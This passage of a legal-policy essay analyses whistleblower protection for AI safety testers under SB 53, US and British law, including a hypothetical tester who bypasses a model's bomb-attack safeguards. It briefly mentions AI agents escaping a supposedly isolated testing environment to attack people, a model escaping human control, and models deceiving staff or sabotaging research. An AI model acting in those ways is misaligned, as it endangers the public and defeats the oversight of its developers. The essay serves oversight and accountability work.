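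In California, she might try to get around the limits of SB 53 by arguing a mistake of law, saying she had thought a conventional bomb counted as one of the weapons in the definition of catastrophic risk. *Babula* would support this argument if a Californian court found the case persuasive, but the definition names four kinds of weapon, and conventional bombs are not among them. A safety tester at a frontier developer would struggle to show that this misreading was reasonable, and she could make the argument only if she had really believed it.

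Even in New York, the doctrine may not protect her, because a court could decide that a 1% chance is too small to be a substantial and specific danger. Her belief would then fail however carefully she had reached it, much as Breeden's did. Suppose a colleague had studied the same results and honestly put the chance at 30%. If a reasonable tester could have reached that figure, the law might protect the colleague, who overestimated the danger, and not the tester, who estimated it correctly. A court could avoid this by following *Braga* and treating the broken safeguard as the danger. Both testers would then have reported the same danger, and their protection would not depend on their estimates.

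## Who decides whether a technical concern was reasonable

Judges do not test AI models, so a court deciding what a reasonable tester could believe must learn this from others. By the time a judge heard a tester's case, her managers, the attorney general's office and perhaps a labour investigator would already have formed a view of her concern, most of them while deciding a question other than whether it was reasonable.

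### From the company to the courtroom

The company decides whether the concern is correct and what to do about it. It has the model, the test records and the specialists, but it loses money if it delays a release. SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, to give the reporting employee monthly updates and to share reports with officers and directors every quarter. The law lets each company choose who assesses the reports. Ganz and Koch recommend a channel that is independent of executives and the legal department, preferably under the board's control.

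An employer's view of a concern does not decide whether the law protects the employee who raised it. Dr Beatt, a cardiologist at a hospital trust in south London, was operating when the trust suspended his head nurse, and the patient died. He argued that her absence had contributed to the death, and raised wider concerns about staffing and safety. A report for the trust called his allegations "entirely without merit", and the trust dismissed him for misconduct. He won in the Court of Appeal in *Beatt v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2017). The employer's belief that a disclosure is unprotected is irrelevant, according to Clarkslegal's *Employer's belief disclosure was not protected was not relevant*. Otherwise, an employer could defeat a claim by sincerely disagreeing with the whistleblower.

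But an internal investigation can change what an employee can reasonably continue to believe. Mills & Reeve's *Reasonableness of whistleblower's belief not set in stone* (2025) describes a man who reported suspected insurance fraud. The law protected his reports only until his employer's further investigation indicated that the claim was genuine. The tester would be in the same position if her company had repeated her tests on the release version and shown her that the safeguard held. Merely telling her that the release team was satisfied should not have the same effect, because it would give her no new facts.

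An agency that receives a report decides whether to act on it, but may lack the power to do so. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken a law. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited AI workers to report "unsafe or illegal conduct" through a confidential portal, but the specific powers listed on Mondaq concern data security, hacking and, from 2027, the disclosure duties in the state's new AI law. She could receive a well-founded warning about a danger that breaks no law and be unable to stop it.

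Ganz and Koch want every agency that takes AI reports to have technical experts or ready access to them. They also recommend deadlines, citing the European Union's whistleblowing directive, which gives the recipient of a report seven days to acknowledge it and three months to provide feedback. Until agencies have that expertise, a court should not infer much from an agency's decision to do nothing, because it may only mean that nobody there understood the report.

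A labour investigator decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated. In aviation, OSHA can leave the underlying safety question to the Federal Aviation Administration, which employs engineers. No federal regulator has that role for frontier AI, so if the AWPA passed, OSHA might have to judge whether a tester's belief was reasonable without a specialist agency to consult. The OceanGate case shows that a second agency helps only if the two agencies communicate.

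If either side objects to OSHA's findings, an administrative law judge at the Labor Department hears the case from the start. Under SB 53, an employee can go to a California court instead. At this stage the judge or court finally has to rule on whether the employee's belief was reasonable. Technical help usually comes from experts hired by the two sides.

In federal court, the judge must first decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear the testimony. The judge can consider whether other people can test the method and how often it gives wrong answers. A specialist who had repeated the tester's bypass of the safeguard should meet this standard. A specialist who wanted to testify that the annual chance of an attack was 1% might not, since nobody knows the error rate of such estimates. The jury could then hear much more expert testimony about the safeguard than about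 the probability of an attack, though the company could still quote the tester's own figure.

### The disinterested observer

John White managed education programmes at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. In 1992 the Air Force was introducing quality standards for colleges that taught on its bases. White told officials that the standards were too burdensome and would reduce the courses available. His supervisor lost confidence in him and moved him to another job. White claimed protection under the Whistleblower Protection Act for disclosing gross mismanagement. The Merit Systems Protection Board accepted his claim because he knew the programme and because other employees in similar jobs shared his belief.

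In the Federal Circuit's *Lachance v. White* (1999), Chief Judge Mayer held that this was not enough. The Board had to decide whether a disinterested observer with the essential facts that White knew or could easily have found out could reasonably conclude that they showed gross mismanagement. Colleagues' opinions were somewhat relevant, but the Board had to examine the evidence for itself and consider whether White or his supporters were biased. In 2012 Congress wrote the disinterested-observer test into the WPA and applied it to disclosures of danger as well.

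The observer is hypothetical, which helps in AI cases because real experts with no stake in the outcome are scarce. Many people who understand frontier models work for a developer, own shares in one or campaign for tighter control of the industry. A judge has to allow for these interests when weighing opinions on either side. Agreement among the tester's colleagues would also carry more weight if two of them had repeated her tests than if they had all relied on her slides.

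The test is generous to employees in two ways. It is enough that the observer *could* reach the employee's conclusion, and the employer cannot rely on facts that the employee could not readily have found out. White still lost in the Federal Circuit in 2004, 12 years after he spoke. In *White v. Department of the Air Force*, Judge Dyk held that an agency's policy is gross mismanagement only if the error is "not debatable among reasonable people". White knew of 22 letters of complaint from 13 institutions, but at least 50 institutions had taken part in the programme. His own lawyer conceded that reasonable people could disagree about the programme.

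Dyk confined that rule to policy disputes about gross mismanagement, and the Federal Circuit later refused to apply it to Teresa Chambers's warnings of danger. If courts applied it to AI dangers, employees would nearly always lose, because reasonable specialists disagree on nearly every prediction about AI. Instead, such disagreement defeats a claim of gross mismanagement under the WPA but helps a claim of danger, since a reasonable observer could see a danger that qualified people take seriously.

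### What an expert has to check

A British case shows how the standard changes with the employee's knowledge. Ihab Korashi, an obstetrician and gynaecologist in Wales, believed that a consultant in his department, whom the courts called Mr A, was incompetent. He complained to the hospital trust, then to the doctors' regulator. In 2006 he told the police that four patients had died because of Mr A's negligence, and the trust suspended Korashi.

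In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board* (2011), Judge McMullen imagined a healthy young man who dies on the operating table while surgeons treat a sports injury. A layperson might reasonably think that somebody had blundered, while an experienced surgeon who knew the risks of the operation might not. McMullen wrote that insiders know more than outsiders and their views deserve respect, but that a surgeon should look at all the material, including the patient's records, before making an accusation.

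Korashi lost, partly because the tribunal also found he had not acted in good faith. A professor who examined the four deaths found no connection with Mr A's competence, and Mr A had not operated on three of the patients. The professor thought Korashi had made the allegation without knowing what was in the hospital records. Korashi's more general concern had some basis, since a team from the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had recommended two years of retraining for Mr A. He might have done better if he had reported only that concern.

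In *Capeling v TFX Group Ltd* (2026), the Employment Appeal Tribunal took a similar approach to an employee who had reported that some contracts were missing and said that this endangered patients. It held that the first tribunal was entitled to find any such belief unreasonable for someone with her position and knowledge.

The *Korashi* standard would require the tester to read the records she could open, including any that described other safeguards on the model. A colleague in marketing who had seen only her summary would have less to check. This is fair as long as the court takes into account that companies limit which records each employee can see. *Lachance* handles these limits better than *Korashi* because it counts only readily ascertainable facts.

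A judge who has read all this evidence may mistakenly decide whether the danger was real instead of whether the employee reasonably believed it was. In *Bibescu v Clare Jenner Ltd t/a Jenner’s* (2026), Lord Fairley, sitting in the Employment Appeal Tribunal, sent a claim back to a new tribunal because the first had applied its own view of reasonableness instead of considering whether the employee's belief was reasonably held, according to the law firm BCLP. That dispute was about whether her disclosures were in the public interest, but a tribunal could easily make the same mistake about a technical belief.

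### When experts disagree a thousandfold

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, the median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%.

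Other groups are less worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting nearer events, gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and hardly converged. Individuals differ much more. Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 30 years, while Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with him, has reportedly put the risk below 0.01%. Both surveys predate the models and incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

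A judge cannot sensibly settle a wide disagreement between experts by averaging their estimates, because two defensible ways of averaging can give very different results. Suppose one expert testifies to a 10% chance of disaster and another to 0.01%. The ordinary average is about 5%. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for numbers that differ by orders of magnitude, is about 0.3%, or one-sixteenth as much.

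An engineer would not win her case just by showing that her fear about AI was reasonable. Almost any such fear seems reasonable, since a court can hardly call her irrational for agreeing with Hinton that there is a 10% chance of extinction. She must also have disclosed information that shows a danger, and under most of the statutes the danger must be specific. Daniel Kokotajlo's call to "pivot to safety" was too general, even though many qualified people shared his fear.

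The surveys are also a poor guide to narrower questions. They concern AI in general over decades, whereas the tester is worried about one model, one weapon and one year. Her belief has several parts, and experts should disagree much less about some of them than about others:

- Another tester can find out whether users can bypass the safeguard by trying it.
- A specialist in explosives can judge whether the model's answers would really help an attacker.
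- Police records give some idea of how many people try to carry out such attacks and how often they fail.
- Hardly anyone knows how many of those people would choose this model and persist with it.

A judge could therefore consider whether a competent specialist who thought the overall risk small would still want someone to check the tester's result before release. Hinton and LeCun might well agree about that. This standard doesn't give sceptics a veto, because the tester's concern can be reasonable even if they reject her estimate of the risk. It also doesn't let her rely on the most pessimistic expert she can find.

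A reasonableness standard works badly for the largest fears. An employee may believe that her company's next model will escape human control, based on a theory about how such systems learn rather than on a test. Specialists would disagree about whether there was anything to check. The judge would then have no good way to decide whether her belief was reasonable, and the outcome might depend on which experts the parties had hired. Legislators can reduce the problem by protecting reports of missing safeguards and failed tests, which do not depend on the theory, but some sincere and possibly correct warnings would still be unprotected.

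### How the nuclear regulator handles dissent

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a formal procedure for its own staff who think that it has made a technical mistake. It calls their objection a differing professional opinion. Under the directive that the NRC (2023) adopted, with one detail about nominations from Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC’s Decision Making*, the procedure worked like this:

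1. The employee normally discusses the disagreement with supervisors, who should be able to resolve most cases.
2. If they cannot, she submits her opinion in writing. It must concern a position that the NRC has already adopted. A programme manager checks that it is eligible.
3. The manager may bring her together with the official who will decide the case, aiming to settle it within 10 business days of the initial check.
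4. If they do not agree, a panel of at least three NRC specialists who are independent of the issue reviews it. The employee may nominate one of them.
5. A senior manager reads the panel's report, makes a decision and explains it to her.
6. An employee, but not a contractor, can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

A review panel that reported to the NRC (2002) recommended the appeal step and also wanted the agency to reduce fear of retaliation. Under the 2023 directive, the NRC aimed to decide an opinion within 135 business days and an appeal within 77, or about ten months in total.

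Staff seldom use the procedure. According to the NRC (2014), they filed 28 opinions between 2004 and 2014, the agency issued 24 decisions, and one employee withdrew. In a staff survey, 15% said they would be unwilling to use the process. The NRC's account does not include how often dissenters persuaded the agency, and without that figure nobody can tell whether the panels were good at recognising valid concerns.

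In one of the better-documented cases, an emergency diesel generator exploded during a test at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. The plant's licence let a reactor run for 10 days with one of its two generators out of service. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62. Troy Pruett, who oversaw the agency's inspectors at Palo Verde and other plants, filed two opinions arguing that the NRC should have refused.

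The panel made 18 observations, many of them critical of the approvals. In calculating the risk, the owner had assumed that no other safety equipment would fail or be unavailable while the generator was broken. NRC staff had ignored guidance not to even review requests for more than 14 days, and had not explained why. They had also rejected a very similar request from another plant. Most of the panel still concluded that the NRC was right to approve the extensions.

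Lochbaum, a critic of the agency, pointed out that its managers had chosen three of the panel's four members. That is a weakness, but it does not prove that the panel was biased, because an approval can be badly reasoned and still be safe. The panel was not unanimous, which would have helped Pruett in a retaliation case. The agreement of a specialist who had studied the evidence would come close to proving that a reasonable person could share his concern.

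In March 2026 the NRC introduced a much faster version, which aims to decide these opinions in 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Reviewers will work on nothing else until they finish, and a screening tool will rank each disagreement by its importance to safety. In two earlier pilots of the new approach, both in its related procedure for decisions that are not yet final, the agency took an average of 7.5 business days.

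An AI company could copy that related procedure for releases it has not yet approved. A panel of its own specialists could examine the model and the test records without revealing secrets outside the company, and three weeks is short enough for the review to affect a launch decision. The screening tool would be harder to copy. Nuclear engineers have spent decades modelling how reactors fail, so they can often tell whether a disagreement is important. At an AI company, the dispute may be about how dangerous the problem is, so a manager who ranked it as minor would in effect have decided the case.

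### Who else could assess a warning

The table compares such a panel with four outside assessors.

| Assessor | Independence | Speed | Secrecy | Access to the company's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company panel on the NRC model | Weak if managers choose most members | Weeks | Strong | Full, if managers allow it |
| Expert appointed by a court | Strong | Months or years, and only after a lawsuit starts | A judge can seal documents | A judge can order it |
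| Third Opinion | Independent of the company | Before the employee reports | Depends on what she reveals | None |
| Government AI institute | Moderate if it needs companies' cooperation | Days or weeks if it has the model | Fairly strong | Mostly voluntary |
| Licensed verifier | Weaker if the company pays | Fast if it already works there | Strong, under contract | Broad |

American judges can appoint their own experts, whom both sides may question, but rarely do. In 1996 a federal judge handling lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the medical evidence, and they took about two years to report. Checking whether a user can bypass one of an AI model's safeguards should take far less time. But a company may change or withdraw the model before trial, so the judge would need to order the company early in the case to keep a copy.

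AIWI's Third Opinion service can help an employee before she takes any risk. As Ganz and Koch describe it, she uses a secure platform to put anonymous questions to independent, jointly selected experts, without revealing confidential information. An expert could tell the tester whether a result like the one she described would normally be alarming, but could not examine the result itself. A favourable answer would help show that her belief was reasonable, although she might have to give up her anonymity to use it in court. Ignoring an unfavourable answer could count against her. SB 53 does not recognise outside experts as recipients, so she would have to be careful not to turn her question into an unprotected disclosure.

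Unlike Third Opinion, a government institute can repeat the test. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, both examine frontier models, largely by agreement with developers. The American centre should count as a federal authority under SB 53, so an employee covered by that law could report to it directly. If the centre already had the model under the voluntary access arrangements of Executive Order 14409, it might be able to check a bypass within days. But it depends on developers' cooperation, and a developer that disliked its findings could stop sharing models.

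The law could give regular access to licensed verifiers, like the auditors that the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require. The company would pay them, as companies pay financial auditors, so a verifier that wants next year's contract would have a reason to be lenient. Legislators could offset this by having a regulator assign the verifier, and by adding verifiers to the list of people an employee may safely report to.

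Whoever assesses the warning should report on what they can test and leave the court to decide whether the concern was reasonable. An institute could establish whether the tester's bypass works and how much help the model then gives. She might have reasonably believed that the bypass worked even if the institute finds that it doesn't. If it does work, the attorney general could show the company stronger evidence than one employee's word, even without the power to stop the release.

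## Good faith, motive and the public interest

Even if a government institute confirmed that the tester's bypass works, her employer could argue that she reported it for the wrong reasons. Suppose the company had refused her a pay rise the week before, and she had told a friend that she looked forward to watching her manager squirm. The danger would be the same, but she could lose the case because of that remark, depending on which of three tests the law applies.

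Under an honest-belief test, an employee must believe what she reports. A motive test concerns why she reports it, and a public-interest test requires that the report serve someone besides her. An employee may honestly report a serious danger out of spite, or report a trivial matter with the best intentions. "Good faith" can mean either honesty or good motive, so a statute that uses the phrase without defining it leaves judges to choose. British law shows how much the choice matters, because Parliament has tried two versions.

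### Street and the ulterior motive

The British rules that took effect in July 1999 required a worker to have a reasonable belief in what she disclosed. She also had to make the disclosure "in good faith", unless she was taking legal advice.

Mrs Street accused the manager of the Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre, where she worked, of impropriety. She then refused to co-operate with an independent investigation, which cleared him and criticised her, according to Personnel Today's *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers Centre*. The centre dismissed her, and an employment tribunal rejected her whistleblowing claim because she had acted out of personal antagonism towards the manager.

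Street argued on appeal that her motive was irrelevant, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004). Lord Justice Auld accepted that the core meaning of good faith is honesty. But because the Act already required a reasonable belief, he concluded that good faith was an additional requirement. He thought Parliament meant to protect disclosures in the public interest, not to help people pursue grudges. Street's honest belief was therefore not enough, as Personnel Today's *This week's case round-up* explained to employers.

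The court held that a disclosure made with mixed motives lacked good faith only if its predominant purpose was ulterior. Auld pointed out that a worker may understandably resent an employer who will not fix a problem, and Lord Justice Wall thought a whistleblower "hardly likely to have warm feelings" for the person she reports.

The investigation cleared the manager, so Street's allegations may have been false. The rule would have applied even if they were true, because the Employment Appeal Tribunal had held earlier in the case that a true disclosure was not necessarily protected.

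Tribunals had to infer motive from whatever evidence they had, sometimes just the tone of a letter. In *Meares v Medway Primary Care Trust* (2010), reported by Employment Cases Update, a nurse answered her manager's letter about her timekeeping by saying she would not be "bullied and harassed" and accusing the manager of "just plain nastiness". The tribunal decided that antagonism had motivated the reply, partly because it thought an employee who genuinely believed she was being bullied would have complained to someone more senior. The appeal tribunal let this finding stand, although nobody had questioned the nurse's motives until the employer's lawyer cross-examined her. She did win an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, because the employer had never given her details of the accusations against her.

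Some workers with a grievance did better. Thompsons Solicitors' *Blowing the whistle* describes a Ms Lucas, whose employer had cut her hours. The appeal tribunal did not think personal antagonism had motivated her. The judges in the nurse's case recalled that the tribunal also wanted cogent evidence for any finding of bad faith, and that it considered bad faith unusual at work.

The predominant-motive test is hardest on people whose first warning fails. An evaluator might politely report a broken safeguard in March, get no answer, lose her place on the project in May and go to a regulator in June. By then she would probably be angry with her manager, and her messages would show it. Those messages would be evidence against her, even though her employer's conduct caused the anger.

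### The 2013 reform

Parliament's main target in 2013 was the use of whistleblowing law for personal contract disputes. In *Parkins v Sodexho* (2001), an employee had complained that he had to operate a machine without supervision, which he said breached his contract. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a duty under an employment contract counted as a "legal obligation" like any other, so employees with purely personal grievances about their contracts could claim to be whistleblowers. Norman Lamb, the minister responsible for the reform, wanted to end this "opportunistic use of the legislation for private purposes".

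Since 25 June 2013, a worker has needed a reasonable belief that her disclosure is in the public interest. That was still the test when the government published *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*, a review of the law, in July 2025.

The 2013 Act also removed the requirement that workers make a disclosure in good faith, meaning with a proper motive, to be protected. A tribunal that finds a bad motive may instead cut the worker's compensation by up to 25%, according to the official notes to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* (2013). A worker awarded £200,000 could therefore lose at most £50,000 for acting out of spite, whereas before the change she could have lost the whole claim.

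That is a great improvement for the worker, but it gives employers a financial reason to keep searching her messages for signs of spite. Motive still affects liability only when a worker takes her disclosure to a wider audience, such as a newspaper, which she must not do for personal gain. Congress has taken nearly the opposite view in the few American statutes that pay whistleblowers for useful information.

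### What counts as the public interest

The Court of Appeal first considered the new requirement in *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017), published by Employment Cases Update. Mohamed Nurmohamed ran the Mayfair office of Chestertons, an estate agent. In 2013 the company linked its sales staff's commission to profits. He studied the internal accounts and told two senior colleagues that the company was understating profits to keep commission down. He put the misstatement at £2 million to £3 million and said it affected more than 100 senior managers. Chestertons dismissed him that October. The employment tribunal found that he was most concerned about himself but also had the other managers in mind.

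Chestertons argued that a report about pay could be in the public interest only if it served people outside the workplace. The charity Public Concern at Work argued that it was enough for the report to serve one person besides the worker who made it. Lord Justice Underhill rejected both rules. He pointed out that under the charity's rule, a complaint about holiday pay could become protected only because the employer had recruited a second person with the same problem. But he did not rule out that a complaint about pay might be in the public interest if the problem affected enough workers.

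He thought four factors could help a tribunal decide:

- how many people's interests the disclosure serves;
- how important those interests are, and how much the wrongdoing affects them;
- what kind of wrongdoing it is, with deliberate acts counting for more than accidents;
- who the alleged wrongdoer is, with large or prominent organisations counting for more.

Nurmohamed won, since he had reported what he reasonably believed were large and deliberate misstatements at a prominent company.

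Underhill kept this test separate from motive. A worker must believe that her disclosure is in the public interest, but this need not be her main reason for making it, and he was inclined to think it need not be a reason at all. She can defend her belief in court with arguments she had not thought of when she made the disclosure.

The tester would easily pass the public interest test, because her warning concerns the lives of up to 200 people and her employer is one of a few companies building frontier models. The factor about wrongdoing fits her case badly, since nobody has broken a law. But Underhill noted that "wrongdoing" was only a convenient label and that the statute might cover situations where nobody was at fault.

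An evaluator who complained that her team had to work 80-hour weeks before a launch would have a harder case. Her working conditions are a private matter, but the public has an interest if exhausted evaluators miss dangerous flaws. Chestertons' lawyer accepted that a report about hospital doctors' excessive hours could be in the public interest because of the risk to patients.

### The American rule on motive

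Congress went further than Parliament for federal employees. Under the 2012 amendments to the WPA, a disclosure keeps its protection whatever the employee's motive. The WPA has no equivalent of the 25% cut. It also has no separate public-interest test, because its list of reportable problems already excludes most private grievances.

Motive can still matter as evidence. If an employee told a friend that she had invented a test result to hurt her manager, she would lose her case because she did not believe her own report. Bias may also explain why an employee overlooked facts that a disinterested observer would have noticed.

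The main argument for considering motive is that people with a grudge are more likely to exaggerate. That is a good reason for officials to check their reports carefully, but not to let an employer punish a report that is honest and well founded. An investigator can find out whether a safeguard fails without knowing why someone reported it. For warnings of danger, the American rule therefore seems better than the British one or the approach of the European Court of Human Rights, which still weighs motive.

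### Lessig's case for a good-faith standard

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who gave free legal advice to Daniel Kokotajlo and other signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter, told TIME he worried that employees would keep quiet because they could not tell what SB 53 protected. Booth (2025) reported in *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* that Lessig would have preferred a standard of good faith, meaning genuine belief, to one that depends on the strength of the employee's evidence, because good faith is a "much simpler standard for a techie to be able to rely upon".

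A test based on the employee's own belief would be simpler for her to apply when she decides whether to speak, because she knows what she believes but can only guess what a judge will later consider reasonable.

The objection to requiring only honesty is that it would protect baseless alarms. Suppose an engineer becomes convinced, after weeks of conversations with a model, that the model has hidden copies of itself in the city's traffic lights. He has no logs or test results, and he ignores colleagues who show him why this is impossible. If honesty were enough, the company could not dismiss him for reporting this to the attorney general, however often he did so.

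In practice, the two standards might be closer than this example suggests, because a jury is less likely to believe an employee was sincere if she had no grounds for her fear. But a company that could no longer attack her reasoning would have to attack her honesty. The trial could then focus mainly on her private messages and character, which would leave her little better off.

Lessig complains that the law makes technical staff act as lawyers or risk analysts. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk causes this more than the words "reasonable cause" do. In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote of protecting experts who work on these models. It is fair to expect experts to have grounds for a warning, but it is much harder for them to work out whether an incident would harm more than 50 people. A good-faith standard would leave that definition in place and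 give an advantage to employees who had not read it. A tester who honestly assumed that the law covered conventional bombs could win a case that a colleague who had looked up the list of weapons would lose.

Auld gave "good faith" an additional meaning in a statute that already required a reasonable belief. An American court would have less reason to add one if good faith were the only standard, but a legislature could avoid the risk by protecting an employee who "honestly believes" her report, whatever her motive.

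### The two standards in SB 53

SB 53 already uses Lessig's standard, but only for access to the anonymous internal channel it requires. A covered employee may use the channel if she "believes in good faith" that her information indicates a danger or violation of the kind the law covers, according to the summary at the start of *SB 53*. Here "good faith" describes her belief, so it most naturally means honesty. But she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that her information indicates such a danger or violation, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains.

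Suppose an employee sends the channel an honest warning that rests on an obvious arithmetic error. If only three people have seen the data, the company may be able to guess who she is. It could then fire her without breaking SB 53's rule against retaliation, because she had no reasonable cause for her belief.

| Rule | Honest belief | Reasonable grounds | Proper motive | Separate public-interest test |
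|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1999 to June 2013 | Required | Required | Required | No |
| UK, since June 2013 | Required | Required | Affects compensation | Yes |
| WPA, since 2012 | Required | Required | Irrelevant | No |
| SB 53, protection from retaliation | Required | Required | Not mentioned | No |
| SB 53, use of the internal channel | Required | Not required | Not mentioned | No |

A lower standard for the channel makes sense, because an internal report burdens the company little and may reveal a problem that the employee only half understands. It makes less sense to protect her under a different standard from the one that invites her to report. Both standards were already in a March 2025 version of the bill summarised by LegiPlex (2025), so the mismatch remained through about six months of amendments.

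Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for requiring more than a good-faith belief, which it calls a departure from standard whistleblower law. That is only partly right, since the WPA and California's section 1102.5 also require reasonable grounds. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, which discusses an earlier draft, makes a narrower proposal to protect good-faith reports even if the risk later proves to be below the threshold. Reasonable cause should already cover careful employees who misjudge the risk, so the change would mainly help honest but careless ones.

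Legislators could remove the mismatch by protecting every honest report made through the internal channel and keeping the reasonable cause requirement only for reports to outside authorities. The engineer worried about traffic lights could then tell his company without fear of dismissal, but would need better evidence before going to the attorney general.

### Mixed motives at AI companies

Employees of AI companies may have many reasons to report a danger besides the danger itself. Teams compete for computing power and credit, so a tester might benefit if her warning delayed a rival team's model. Under *Street*, her protection would have depended on whether rivalry or safety was her main motive, which she might not have known herself.

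Ideology is harder to classify. An employee who thinks nobody should build more powerful AI may want to stop every release. Her employer could call that an ulterior motive, and she could reply that preventing disasters is the purpose of the law. A judge who had to choose between these descriptions would come close to ruling on her politics. Her views are more relevant to whether she weighed the evidence fairly. If she has already reported twelve releases and independent tests cleared them all, a court should look closely at her grounds for reporting a thirteenth.

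A pay dispute causes trouble for a whistleblower mainly because it gives the company another explanation for dismissing her. If she had spent a month arguing about her equity, the company could say that it fired her for how she behaved in those arguments. A court can examine that defence, which concerns the company's motive, without deciding whether her own motives were good.

An employee who plans to join a competitor has the most obvious conflict of interest, because she knows her old employer's secrets and may profit from delaying its product. Even then, a motive test is a crude safeguard. The competitor does not get her results if she gives them only to the attorney general, and if she takes the files to her new job, her old employer can sue her for misusing trade secrets even if her fears about the model were sincere.

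## When breaking a voluntary safety commitment becomes reportable

Under a violation trigger, the tester is unprotected whatever her motives, because no law forbids the release. Legislators can change that by requiring companies to keep their own safety commitments, without deciding which models are too dangerous to release. Breaking a commitment would then violate the law, and an employee who reported it would have ordinary whistleblower protection.

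### How SB 53 makes a promise binding

Until the end of 2025, a frontier developer in California could publish a safety framework and then ignore it without breaking any law written for such documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) changed this for large frontier developers, those that had annual revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. The law works in steps:

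1. The company must write a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. They include how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews those safeguards before deciding to release a model, and how it manages risks from using its models internally.
2. It must publish the framework, and must "implement" and "comply with" it.
3. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is doing so, although a statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.
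4. If it breaks the framework or makes such a statement, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can.
5. Since the company has then violated a state statute, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it with reasonable cause.

Unlike SB 53's danger trigger, this route is open to engineers and accountants as well as safety testers. They can report to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services, without having to estimate how many people might die.

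The ban on false statements also helps employees when a framework promises little. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. An employee who knows that the company left out an alarming result may be able to report the summary as misleading, even if the framework did not forbid the release. LawAI points out that employees previously had no legal protection for correcting such statements, though the protection they now have covers only reports to the authorities, not public disclosures.

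After the Hugging Face incident, state attorneys general complained in a letter to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) that the company had not confirmed that its "secure and isolated" testing environment really was. If a company had publicly relied on such isolation as a safeguard against catastrophic risk, an employee who knew that agents could reach the internet could have reported that the company's statement was false before the agents attacked anyone.

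A company can change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for the justification. An employee might therefore report a breach of the published version on 10 March and learn a week later that the company had changed the rule on 1 March. Her belief that the company had broken its framework should still count as reasonable unless the company had told her about the change. Once she knows about it, however, she can no longer treat the same conduct as a violation.

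### The test case with a wider framework

Suppose the tester's employer is a large frontier developer and its framework does cover conventional explosives. The company promises not to approve a release until the model's safeguards have withstood attempts to get substantial help with an attack. The tester gets past the safeguards, her managers approve the release anyway, and she tells the attorney general. The other facts stay the same.

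Her case now depends mainly on whether the safeguards withstood the tests, which another tester can check. No judge has to decide whether a 1% chance of an attack is a substantial danger, and it makes no difference whether the attack would kill 20 people or 200. Federal trade-secret immunity, which did not help her when she suspected no violation, should now cover what she tells the attorney general in confidence.

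The wording of the promise still matters. If the company had promised only not to *release* such a model, it would not have broken the promise when she reported the plan, and it could argue that section 1102.5 protects reports of violations but not of plans. A promise about testing or approval is more useful to an employee because the company can break it before anyone is in danger.

The definitions in SB 53 create another difficulty for her. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and those risks do not include an attack with a conventional bomb. The company could say that its chapter on explosives is a voluntary extra in the same document. She could reply that the law penalises a company for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" and does not divide the document into binding and optional chapters. Her argument seems at least reasonable,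 which may be all she needs under section 1102.5. She would not have this problem if she had found the same fault in the safeguards for nerve agents.

She would also lose her protection if her employer's revenues were below $500 million. SB 53 bars smaller frontier developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to have or follow a framework.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

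OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman called it the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the company's framework, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but said it was taking a precautionary approach.

Within days, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore the law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The group said OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards that the framework requires at the High level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

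The dispute is about one table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the risks column describes the relevant danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI said that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had this autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it.

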